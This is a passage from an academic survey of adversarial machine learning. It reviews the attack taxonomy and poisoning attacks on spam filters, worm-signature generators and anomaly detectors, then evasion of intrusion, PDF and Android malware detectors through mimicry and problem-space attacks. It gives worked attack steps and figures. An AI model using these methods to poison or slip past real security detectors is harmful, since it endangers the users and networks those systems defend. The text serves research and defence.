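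The four-step game does not cover this new violation. Its last step tests for wrong predictions, but an attacker can extract private information from a model whose predictions are all correct.

### Matching defences to classes

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues assigned defences to the classes in their table, but called this part of their work speculative. They proposed regularisation against all causative attacks and information hiding against all exploratory ones. They added randomisation for targeted causative attacks and for targeted exploratory attacks on integrity.

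Regularisation makes the learner minimise its training error plus a penalty, λJ(f), for complex rules. The penalty makes the learner depend less on the exact data, which gives an attacker less influence. Suppose a detector estimates the normal level of traffic from ten readings. Nine are 0, and the tenth, planted by an attacker, is 10. Minimising the total squared error gives the average, 1. Adding a penalty of 10 times the square of the estimate lowers the result to 0.5. But if normal traffic rises to 2 in all ten readings, the penalised estimate is only 1. Barreno and colleagues recognised that a learner that resists manipulation also adapts less to legitimate data.

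Randomisation varies the position of the decision boundary. This makes a targeted attack harder, because the attacker needs one particular point to fall on the right side of the boundary, but it also raises the learner's ordinary error rate. Information hiding means keeping the training data or the features secret. The group assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm and doubted that secrecy about the data would help much, since most attackers know something about the problem the system is learning to solve.

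In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that a randomised classifier only makes an attacker work harder for the same information, and would probably suit few situations. Huang and colleagues reported few positive results for randomisation against integrity or availability attacks, but called it crucial to differential privacy. Its best-supported use was therefore against privacy violations, which the 2006 table did not include.

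The specificity axis mattered for at least one defence. In the 2010 tests on the SpamBayes filter, a method that rejected harmful training messages caught every message from an indiscriminate attack, but at most a quarter of those from a targeted attack.

### Problems with the categories

Despite its name, the exploratory class includes attackers who learn nothing. Barreno and colleagues put Wittel and Wu's attack in this class, although the spammer gets no feedback. In 2010 they partly fixed the naming problem by calling exploratory attacks that query the classifier "probing attacks" and discussing defences against them separately. A defender can hide training data or choose features that are hard to disguise, and if the attacker probes, can also limit or falsify the feedback. Blocking remote images, for example, would have stopped Graham-Cumming's web bugs.

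However, probing did not become a separate class. Joseph and Nelson's later textbook, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* like the 2011 paper, still put both privacy-preserving learning and near-optimal evasion under exploratory attacks.

The group always described specificity as a spectrum, and Huang and colleagues said they used only its two ends for simplicity. The boundary between targeted and indiscriminate attacks is unclear. The 2006 definition of a targeted attack includes attacks on a small set of points, while the 2010 table gives "any of several spams" as an example of an indiscriminate attack, so an attacker with five versions of an advertisement could fit either description.

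"Indiscriminate" also means different things in the two columns of the table. An indiscriminate integrity attack needs only one success of any kind, which is easier than getting a particular message through, while an indiscriminate availability attack aims to cause many errors at once. The target can also be a person rather than an input. The 2010 paper describes a spammer who puts a victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign, so that bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints flood the victim's inbox. The paper acknowledges that such an attack cannot target a particular message, but calls it targeted if it aims at a particular person.

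### Sorting the literature

Specificity separated the existing research less than influence and violation did. When Barreno and colleagues sorted ten works into their eight classes in 2010, seven appeared as both targeted and indiscriminate, including all four on causative attacks. Kearns and Li's theorem appeared in all four causative classes because it concerns any malicious errors in the training data.

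The two cells for exploratory availability attacks had only one entry between them, a study by Moore and colleagues of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm computers whether or not they use machine learning. Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers who want to deny service but cannot influence training have easier methods than attacking the learner.

Their hypothetical examples support this. One is a flood of replies to a forged address, and another is an intrusion that seems to come from an innocent machine. In a third, an attacker sends many emails with images to a filter that is slow to analyse them. None of these attacks requires the classifier to make a mistake, since the replies are not spam, the intrusions are real, and a slow filter can still be accurate. The 2006 paper had mentioned an attack that fits the class better, in which the attacker alters normal inputs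 so that the learner misclassifies them, but this requires some control over legitimate traffic.

The scheme also has no axis for what the attacker knows. Barreno observed that many of the classes depend on what the attacker knows about the learner's internal state. Huang and colleagues wrote that the taxonomy only partly describes an attacker's objectives and capabilities, and they discussed knowledge of the algorithm, features and data separately. As a result, very different attacks can share a cell. Wittel and Wu's attack needs no queries, while Lowd and Meek's strongest good-word attack needs more than 60,000, so cutting off feedback would stop only the second. The 2010 survey still put both papers in the same two cells.

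## Poisoning of spam filters, worm signatures and anomaly detectors

An attacker can rarely edit the data a detector has already learned from, but can often add to it. Spam filters retrain on the mail they receive. Security researchers collect new malware from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) identifies both as places where an attacker could plant training data. Detectors need fresh data because attackers keep changing their methods, but some of that data comes from the attackers themselves. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the risk as especially high when a system retrains on data that people have not labelled or have only partly labelled.

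### Teaching a spam filter to block good mail

Barreno and his colleagues used their eight-class taxonomy to look for attacks that had received little study. They chose causative availability attacks, in which the attacker sends messages that train a spam filter to block legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed two such attacks on SpamBayes.

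"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" (2008) assumes that the filter will train on the attacker's emails and always learn them as spam. An organisation that retrains every week on all its mail will include these messages in its training data. If employees label the mail by hand, they will correctly mark the messages as spam. The attacker controls the body of each email but not its headers.

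SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 50 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails. The word's score is 0.09. If the filter then trains on 101 attack emails containing "invoice", the score rises to 0.68. A word ten times as common in both kinds of mail would start at the same score but rise only to 0.23. Huang and colleagues noted that rare words are the easiest to turn into signs of spam, but are less likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants blocked.

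A word's score does not depend on the other words in the attack email, and raising that score never lowers the spam score of a later message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does the most damage by including every possible word. The dictionary attack approximates this with a long word list. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussions. The Usenet list did more damage because it contained the slang and misspellings that people use in email. When attack emails made up about 1% of the training set (101 added to 10,000 ordinary emails), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

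The 1% figure is a share of messages, but the attack needs a large amount of text because each message is very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

An attacker who wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, can use a much shorter list of words. This focused attack sends spam containing words the attacker expects in the target, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tested it on 20 randomly chosen emails and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise much more than those of the other words fall. The number of attack emails is unclear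 because the paper gives it as both 300 and 16% of the original mailbox, and 300 is 6% of 5,000.

### Defences, and whether anyone needed them

The main defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, "reject on negative impact" (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares their results on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the email if adding it worsens the results too much. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

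RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam because it measures harm to mail that has already arrived, and a focused attack harms an email the victim has not yet received. The group's later tests, described in the previous section, showed the same weakness.

Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. The defence trained a filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. Under attack, this filter never classed legitimate mail as spam. However, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, the filter classed almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it by hand.

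In 2006, vendors disagreed about whether poisoning worked at all. Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence that year and judged the threat real, "but either impractical or defeatable". His own attack, which was meant to get spam delivered, needed 100 extra emails for each genuine spam message. The dictionary attack, which was meant to block legitimate mail, needed about one attack email for every 100 messages in the training set, so poisoning for that purpose was much more practical than his verdict suggested.

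In an earlier experiment of this kind, in 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that filters ignore common words, or treat any word an attacker could easily guess as neutral.

Justin Mason, one of the three, responded to the Berkeley paper on the SpamBayes mailing list. In *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), he wrote that the attack closely resembled the one from 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He thought that RONI might be worth implementing and that limiting the number of words learned from each message might also help. This is only one person's observation, but the Berkeley experiments don't contradict it, because they tested whether the attack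 worked, not whether anyone used it. One possible explanation is that a dictionary attack gets advertisements read only if the victim becomes annoyed enough to turn off the filter or search the blocked mail.

### Signatures that miss worms

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. Firewalls can stop a worm by searching traffic for its signature, a set of byte strings that identifies it. Writing signatures by hand takes too long when a worm spreads quickly, so researchers built systems that learn them. One such system, Polygraph, was meant to catch polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their bytes in every copy. Even these worms often need certain fixed bytes to exploit a flaw in the target's software. Polygraph looks for those bytes by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic.

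The worm's author decides what most of the suspicious traffic contains. Newsome, Karp and Song, who created Polygraph, showed in *Paragraph* (2006) how an attacker could exploit this even if every training sample has the correct label.

Red herring attacks target Polygraph's conjunction learner, which builds a signature from every string that all the suspicious samples share. In the "dropped" version, each copy of the worm initially contains the same 400 useless strings, so the signature requires all 400. The worm then stops including one of them, and the signature no longer matches. The learner needs another sample to remove that string from the signature, and by then the worm can drop the next one. As a result, the signature catches nothing until the learner has received 400 samples.

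This requires the worm to know when the signature has changed. The "randomised" version avoids the problem by including each of α useless strings with probability p. After s samples, about α × p^s of the strings will have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature requires them all. The expected share of new copies that it misses is then:

1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of copies after 10 samples, 52% after 200 and about 1% after 1,000.

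Newsome and colleagues calculated how far a worm could spread during this delay. In their model, the worm scans all 2^32 internet addresses at random, one million computers are vulnerable, and the defender monitors 1,000 addresses. Between one sample and the next, an unblocked worm infects about a thousandth of the remaining vulnerable computers. The worm infects 4,990 computers (0.5%) if Polygraph needs five samples, and 33% (1 − 0.999^400) if it needs 400. The randomised attack infected 30.5% with p = 0.999. These estimates understate the spread in one respect, because the model assumes that every new signature reaches all computers immediately.

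### Signatures that block legitimate traffic

Red herrings make a signature too narrow because the added strings do not occur in normal traffic. An attacker can also add strings found in legitimate requests, and the signature may then match those requests.

The correlated outlier attack can make Polygraph's Bayes learner, which scores strings much as a spam filter scores words, give some normal requests higher scores than the worm. Newsome and colleagues suggested using strings that occur together in a small but significant share of normal traffic, such as one type of request that makes up 5% of it. Suppose there are ten such strings, and each copy of the worm includes three at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of normal ones, so it multiplies the odds that a message is a worm by six. The three strings in a worm multiply the odds by 216, while the ten in a normal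 request of this type multiply them by about 60 million. The worm's own fixed bytes also raise its score, but the normal request still scores higher unless those bytes occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 normal messages.

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then also blocks the normal requests, and raising it enough to admit them lets every copy of the worm through. The same poisoned data can therefore cause an availability violation or an integrity violation, depending on which error the operator prefers. Newsome and colleagues expected few sites to tolerate the blocked requests, so the worm would usually get through. Nelson and colleagues classed the attack under availability and noted that nobody had evaluated it against a real system.

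The red herring and correlated outlier attacks put extra strings into genuine worms. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) instead describes a worm that sends a harmless decoy with every copy of itself. Many systems collect suspicious traffic based on its source or destination, so a decoy sent from the same infected computer to the same honeypot as the worm also ends up in the suspicious pool.

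The Polygraph paper had reported that the system could tolerate a pool in which 80% of the samples were noise. To cope with noise, the conjunction learner groups samples before it extracts signatures, giving priority to groups whose shared strings are rare in normal traffic. Each decoy therefore contains some random bytes copied from the worm it accompanies. These bytes are rarer in normal traffic than the worm's fixed bytes, so the learner groups each worm with its decoy instead of with other worms. The resulting signatures consist largely of random bytes that the worm's next copy will not contain.

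The same decoys can mislead the Bayes learner if they also include fragments of a string from normal traffic. In one test, Perdisci and colleagues used all the nine-character fragments of two such strings. "Firefox/0.10.1", a browser name, appeared in 12.2% of a sample of web requests, and "shockwave-flash" appeared in 11.9%. The browser name contains six such fragments, so every request from that browser matched six strings that the learner associated with the worm. One decoy per worm, or 50% noise, was enough to make the signature useless. The 80% figure had therefore overstated how well the system would withstand noise that an attacker designed. Polygraph's software was not public, so the tests used a version that Perdisci and colleagues wrote from the published description.

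Newsome and colleagues replied that a defender could exclude decoys by checking whether each sample takes control of the program it attacks. This monitoring slows a server considerably, but the defender needs it only for collecting training samples. The check does not stop red herring or correlated outlier attacks, because the samples in those attacks are real worms.

An attacker who only wants to block traffic doesn't need a worm. Chung and Mok showed this in 2006 with "allergy" attacks on Autograph, another signature generator. As Huang and colleagues explain, Autograph identifies computers that scan the network, then learns blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker scans the network so that Autograph identifies their computer, then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests for some resource. Autograph learns a rule that blocks everyone's access to that resource.

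### Moving the boundary of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything else. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed a very simple one that represents each event as a point and accepts any point within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. It adds every point it accepts to the training data and recalculates the average. The attacker wants it to accept an intrusion that is currently too far from the average to be accepted.

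The detector never trains on points it rejects, so submitting the intrusion itself achieves nothing. The attacker should instead submit a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion, wait for the centre to move, and repeat. Suppose there are N clean points at the start. The i-th attack point lies one radius from the current centre and becomes one of N + i points in the average, so it moves the centre by 1/(N + i) radii. After M attack points, the total movement D, measured in radii, is:

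D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)

This sum is at most the area under the curve 1/x between N and N + M, which is ln(1 + M/N). Rearranging D ≤ ln(1 + M/N) gives the bound that Barreno and colleagues stated:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, an attacker needs at least 1,719 attack points to move the centre by one radius, about 6,389 to move it by two, and about 19,086 to move it by three. The number grows this quickly because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves the centre less.

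The attacker also has to spread the points over many rounds of retraining. If the detector receives all 6,389 points in one batch, the centre moves only 0.86 radii. In a version of the model with no clean data at the start, a shift of five radii takes at least 55 points if the number of rounds is unlimited, but 3,125 if the detector retrains only six times. Infrequent retraining makes this attack harder, although it makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

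The model favours the attacker in most respects, since the attacker knows the detector's current state and supplies all the new data. But it also assumes that the detector keeps its old data forever. If each new point instead replaces an old one at the current centre, every attack point moves the centre by 1/N radii. With 1,000 points in memory, 2,000 attack points move it two radii, and the number of points needed grows linearly with distance rather than exponentially.

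In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derived bounds on what an attacker can gain by poisoning when the attacker supplies only a certain percentage of the traffic, and when the detector's false positive rate must stay below a limit. They found that poisoning works well without such constraints, but that suitable constraints put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain.

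A simplified calculation shows how a limited share of traffic can have this effect. Suppose the detector again replaces old points, all normal points lie at the original centre, and the attacker sends a share v of new points. When the centre is d radii from where it started, an attack point pushes it 1/N radii further and a normal point pulls it back by d/N radii. These movements balance on average when d = v/(1 − v). An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by about 0.11 radii, and continuing the attack for longer does not move it further.

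An attacker who controls more than half of the traffic can push the centre more than one radius away. The detector then rejects the normal points that had been pulling the centre back, so nothing stops the attacker from moving it further. A limit on false positives matters at this stage because an operator who notices that the detector is rejecting normal traffic can intervene.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

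In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues studied a more realistic detector, which internet providers can use to find the floods of traffic in denial-of-service attacks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats the main patterns of variation across the network's links as normal and raises an alarm when too much traffic doesn't fit them.

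Before the real attack, the adversary sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route that the flood will later take. According to a 2011 summary of the work by Huang and colleagues, the aim is to increase the variance of traffic on that route. PCA then treats large swings there as part of the normal pattern, so the later flood stands out less, which makes this an integrity violation.

A sudden increase in chaff might attract attention. Rubinstein and colleagues described "boiling frog" poisoning, in which the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week, while the detector retrains on the resulting traffic. They tested weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15, which double the volume of chaff in about 70, 35, 14 and 5 weeks. Within a few weeks, the two faster schedules substantially increased the share of floods that the detector missed. The slower ones took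 many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

The ANTIDOTE defence replaces variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme readings can barely affect. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median. Take ten readings of traffic on a route: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their variance is 1.2 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If chaff raises the last reading from 12 to 32, the variance jumps to 45.2, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. A detector based on the second measure is much less likely to treat that route as naturally variable. But an attacker who can alter more than half of the readings can change the median too.

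### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Each of these attacks relied on someone finding a weakness in one particular learner. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead described poisoning as calculating which training example would do the most damage. They applied this to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it.

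The attacker adds one example with a fixed label and can choose its position, x. To measure the damage, the attacker uses a separate set of labelled examples and adds up the SVM's loss on them:

maximise over x: Σ max(0, 1 − y_k × f_x(x_k))

Here f_x is the SVM trained with the attack example included, and y_k is the true label of example x_k, either +1 or −1. A correctly classified example adds nothing to the loss when y_k × f_x(x_k) is 1.5, and adds 0.6 when it is 0.4. A misclassified example for which the product is −0.5 adds 1.5.

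The difficulty is that f_x changes whenever the attack example moves, and retraining the SVM for every possible position would take too long. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that a very small movement changes the trained SVM smoothly, as long as no training example starts or stops being a support vector. This gave them a formula for the gradient, the direction in which moving the attack example increases the loss fastest. The attack then proceeds as follows:

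1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Retrain the SVM with this example included.
3. Calculate the gradient and move the example a small step in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The search can stop at a position that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It still found positions that did considerable damage on artificial data with 25 training examples per class. Biggio and colleagues also tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with tasks such as telling a 7 from a 1. According to a later survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned example raised the error rate to between 15% and 20%.

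These results apply to an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that knowing the training set was generally unrealistic and presented their attack as a worst case, but suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. The attacker must also get the example into the training set with the wrong label. A dictionary attack on a spam filter does this easily, because its emails contain the vocabulary of legitimate mail and the victim labels them as spam. Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack on SpamBayes by reasoning about word scores, whereas gradient ascent can search for a damaging example even when each feature's effect depends on all the others.

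## Evading malware and intrusion detectors, and the limits of feature space

Biggio and colleagues' poisoning search could move a training example in whatever direction most harmed the classifier. This causes little trouble with handwritten digits, because almost any list of pixel values is an image. Spam is nearly as easy to alter, since an email with the word "meeting" added is still an email and still advertises pills. Programs and network traffic are harder to alter. An attacker who changes the feature values used by a malware detector needs a real file that has those values, runs, and still does its damage.

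A model's feature space consists of the numbers it computes on, and the problem space consists of the real objects, such as files, packets and emails. Most attacks in the spam literature worked in both spaces, so researchers seldom had to say which they meant. Researchers studying intrusion detectors had encountered the difference two years before Dalvi and colleagues published their spam game.

### Mimicry attacks

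Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls. These are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. During training, pH records every sequence of six consecutive calls it observes. Afterwards, it treats any unfamiliar sequence as a sign of intrusion.

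A mimicry attack does its harm using only behaviour that the detector has learned as normal. The attacker pads the harmful system calls with others that have no effect, until every six consecutive calls match a sequence in the detector's database. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as padding. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can approximate its database by looking at similar machines, and has already taken control of a program without triggering an alarm.

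Wagner and Soto tried this on one published exploit for a file-transfer server, after training pH on two days of downloads. Padding alone did not work, because the exploit used three calls that no sequence in the database could reach. They therefore replaced the exploit's last step with a different harmful action. Their search program then found a sequence of more than 100 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack, and pH's database contained every run in it.

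Wagner and Soto studied only one exploit, so their result does not give an evasion rate. They also acknowledged that they checked the sequence against the database without building it into a working attack. The result still shows how much a detector's choice of features matters. pH recorded the names of calls but not their arguments, so it could not distinguish opening a harmless library from opening the password file.

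### Blending into network traffic

PAYL, a detector for network traffic, records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length, and raises an alarm if a packet's frequencies differ too much from that record. A second version counts pairs of adjacent bytes. Polymorphic worms can evade signature matching, but their scrambled bytes still look unlike ordinary web traffic. *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* described a worm that reduces this difference by imitating the normal traffic it observes. Three anomaly detectors, including PAYL, could not detect it reliably.

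Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, measured how much traffic such an attacker has to see. The attacker knows PAYL's features and algorithm but not its learned profile. They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, over four million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from one other day. The attacker's estimate of the profile stabilized after 8 to 40 packets of a given length.

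The sample was again one attack, this time against Windows Media Services, so the useful measure is how many packets the attacker had to spread it over. When PAYL's threshold was set to flag 1% of normal packets, the attacker needed 2 to 12 packets, depending on their length and the version of PAYL. When it was set to flag 10%, a rate few operators would tolerate, the attacker never needed more than 17. Counting pairs of bytes helped PAYL only slightly, because the pairs in normal traffic vary so much that the alarm threshold has to be very high.

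A blended packet must also contain whatever the victim's computer needs to recover the original attack. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the best disguise under this condition is NP-complete, even for simple encodings. In practice, however, a commercial solver came within 0.2% of the best possible match against the single-byte version of PAYL, in 6.5 seconds on average. As with Dalvi and colleagues' knapsack problem, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in the cases an attacker meets.

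### PDF detectors and less informed attackers

PDFrate is a learned detector of malicious PDF files. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov used it to study attackers who lack full knowledge of their target, which they considered the usual situation for a system deployed online. Such attackers can still gather a good deal of information from other sources. Šrndić and Laskov classified evasion strategies by what is available to the attacker and tested examples of each. Even simple attacks substantially reduced PDFrate's scores and its detection accuracy.

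PDFrate's developers had proposed a defence against evasion. Šrndić and Laskov found that it worked only against the exact attack the defender had anticipated. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter had the same weakness.

In 2016, Xu, Qi and Evans went further by assuming an attacker who knew nothing about the model's internals. Their program made random changes to a malicious PDF and used the detector's responses to guide further changes, a method called genetic programming. It ran variants in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that they still produced the malicious network activity. For each of 500 malicious files, it found a variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded a second detector, Hidost.

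The attack did not have to turn features back into a file, because every candidate was already a file. The 100% rate applies to two detectors that relied on superficial features of a file's structure and metadata. One feature the search exposed was the presence of font objects, which has nothing to do with whether a PDF is harmful. A defender who noticed this could remove the feature and stop any variant that depended on it.

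### From features back to files

By 2019 there were attacks of this kind on PDFs, Windows programs, Android apps and source code, but no common way to compare them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues supplied one in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They represent feature extraction as a function φ that turns an object z into a feature vector x. Evasion in feature space means finding a change δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. The attacker then has to find an object whose features are x + δ, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

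An attacker can trace how a small change to a pixel affects an image model's output, so the gradient indicates how to alter the image itself. An attacker can't do the same with a program, because many different programs can have the same feature vector, as pH's treatment of arguments illustrates, and some vectors don't correspond to any program.

An example with invented values shows how this defeats the easiest attack. A malicious app makes money by sending text messages to premium-rate phone numbers. A linear detector with the weights below blocks any app that scores above 3.5.

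| Feature | Weight | In the original app |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +3 | Yes |
| Asks permission to send text messages | +2 | Yes |
| Shows the user's position on a map | −2 | No |
| Asks permission to read the location | +1 | No |
| Has a help page | −1 | No |

The app scores 5. In feature space, any one of three changes is enough to evade the detector. Removing "sends text messages" lowers the score to 2, but the app then earns nothing. Removing the permission to send them lowers it to 3, but the phone will block the messages. Adding the map also lowers it to 3, but the app needs permission to read the location before it can show the user's position, and that permission raises the score to 4. The fewest changes that evade the detector and leave a working malicious app are three, rather than the one calculated in feature space. They are adding the map, the location permission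 and the help page, which together give a score of 3.

Pierazzi and colleagues call features such as the location permission side-effect features, written η. The attacker did not want them, but the object needs them in order to be valid. The attacker's problem is then to find a sequence of changes T to the object itself:

minimise over T: f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

f is negative when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the example, f is the score minus 3.5. Adding the map alone would make f −0.5, but the side effect raises it to +0.5. An attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance for real software, and the same inserted code can have different side effects in different programs.

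T also has to satisfy four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker is able to make. An attacker might be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests, as Xu, Qi and Evans did in their sandbox.
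- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives ordinary clean-up by software that involves no learning, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack is possible only if a feature-space attack is possible under the corresponding limits on features. They also proved that if a feature-space attack is possible and the attacker knows how to produce every permitted feature change in a real object, then a problem-space attack is possible too. Attackers who modify images come close to having this knowledge because they can set each pixel independently, but attackers who modify software rarely do.

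### The Android experiment

To test whether all four constraints could be met at scale, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that records which components an Android app contains. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so an attacker must change more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The attacker knew everything about both detectors.

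The attack inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The inserted code never ran, so the malicious behaviour did not change. The attack disguised the fact that the code never ran, so that standard analysis would not delete it as redundant. The code also looked realistic because it came from real apps.

The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of them (90%), while the hardened Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%). The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the modification tool managed to build. The tool succeeded for 89.5% of apps when the attacker aimed just to get past DREBIN, and for 73.3% when the attacker wanted Sec-SVM to class the app as clearly harmless. Those are also the evasion rates if failed builds count as failed attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues attributed the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined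 attacker could presumably fix.

Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps. The check that modified apps still worked was fairly light, consisting only of installing and starting them on an emulator. The argument that the malicious behaviour survived rests mainly on the attack's design.

### Do feature-space results overstate the danger?

One objection to feature-space attacks is that many of the altered vectors don't correspond to anything that works. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing a program's instruction to write to a file with an instruction to read one, which changes a single feature but may break the program. It also isn't clear what a "small" change would be, since reading a file and writing to the system registry differ from writing to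 a file in unrelated ways.

Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier attack on Android detectors by Yang and colleagues broke most of the apps it modified. On average, apps failed after ten or more changes, and evading the Sec-SVM detector takes more than 50. An experiment that altered only feature vectors would have missed those failures.

Sec-SVM, by contrast, looked safer in feature space than it was. Its designers measured robustness by the number of features an attacker must change, and by that measure it was harder to evade than DREBIN. But one piece of transplanted code can change many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM needed more feature changes than those that evaded DREBIN, yet the two groups differed little in size and other software statistics.

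Evidence from network traffic is harder to interpret. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) explains that such data is constrained because its features come in different types and depend on one another, and the attacker cannot control some of them. The paper cites work by Sheatsley in which attacks that obeyed constraints of this kind still caused misclassification rates above 95%. Its own attacks caused high error rates in eleven models on two public data sets. However, the records in those data sets are derived from traffic, and a record that fools a model may not correspond to packets that anyone could send.

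The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an experiment can overstate or understate what attackers can do, depending on the limits it imposes. Letting every feature vary freely will include attacks that nobody can carry out, while capping the number of changed features may exclude attacks that are easy in practice. For example, Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 changes in their study of Android malware, but nothing about an Android app stops an attacker from making 50. Feature-space tests are still useful for ruling attacks out if their limits are no stricter than the real ones, but showing that an attack works requires building the object and running it.

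Most of these attacks, like the good-word attacks on spam filters, add harmless material and leave the harmful part unchanged. To defend against them, Incer and colleagues proposed a monotonic classifier for malware, in which adding features, such as the map or the help page in the toy example, can never make a program look more innocent. Pierazzi and colleagues note that on Windows malware this approach produced many false positives and reduced detection by 13% on average. They also suspected that an attacker could do the reverse and hide a little malicious code in a harmless app, but they had not tested this.

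### Why general taxonomies left it out

None of the Berkeley group's three axes covers whether an attack produces a real object. The group knew of the problem, since Pierazzi and colleagues list its 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues among the works that had identified the inverse mapping problem. But the axes describe what an attacker influences and wants, whereas the limits on building an object depend on the kind of object. A rule about Android permissions, for example, doesn't apply to PDFs. Even Alhajjar and colleagues, who discuss the constraints on network data at length, sort attacks only by timing, information and goals.

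Rosenberg and colleagues observe that most research on these attacks, including work published at security conferences, used images, although malware has far more obvious adversaries. They attribute this partly to the popularity of image recognition and partly to the difficulty of carrying out a complete attack on a security product. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, of which roughly 40 concerned malware, and many of those worked only in feature space. Researchers who worked on images had no use for a separate category of feature-space attacks, because changing the vector already changed the picture.

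## Describing the attacker, and testing a classifier before deployment

To predict whether a new spam filter will withstand an attack, a designer needs to know more than the attack's class in the Berkeley taxonomy, which has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. Starting in 2009, researchers specified what the attacker wants, knows and can do in enough detail to calculate or simulate the damage.

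### Calculating the worst case

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed to do this by calculation. In their later paper on anomaly detection, Kloft and Laskov set out the method in four steps:

1. Describe the learning process and the attack formally, including the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and which data the attacker can alter.
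2. State the limits on the attacker, such as a maximum share of the traffic.
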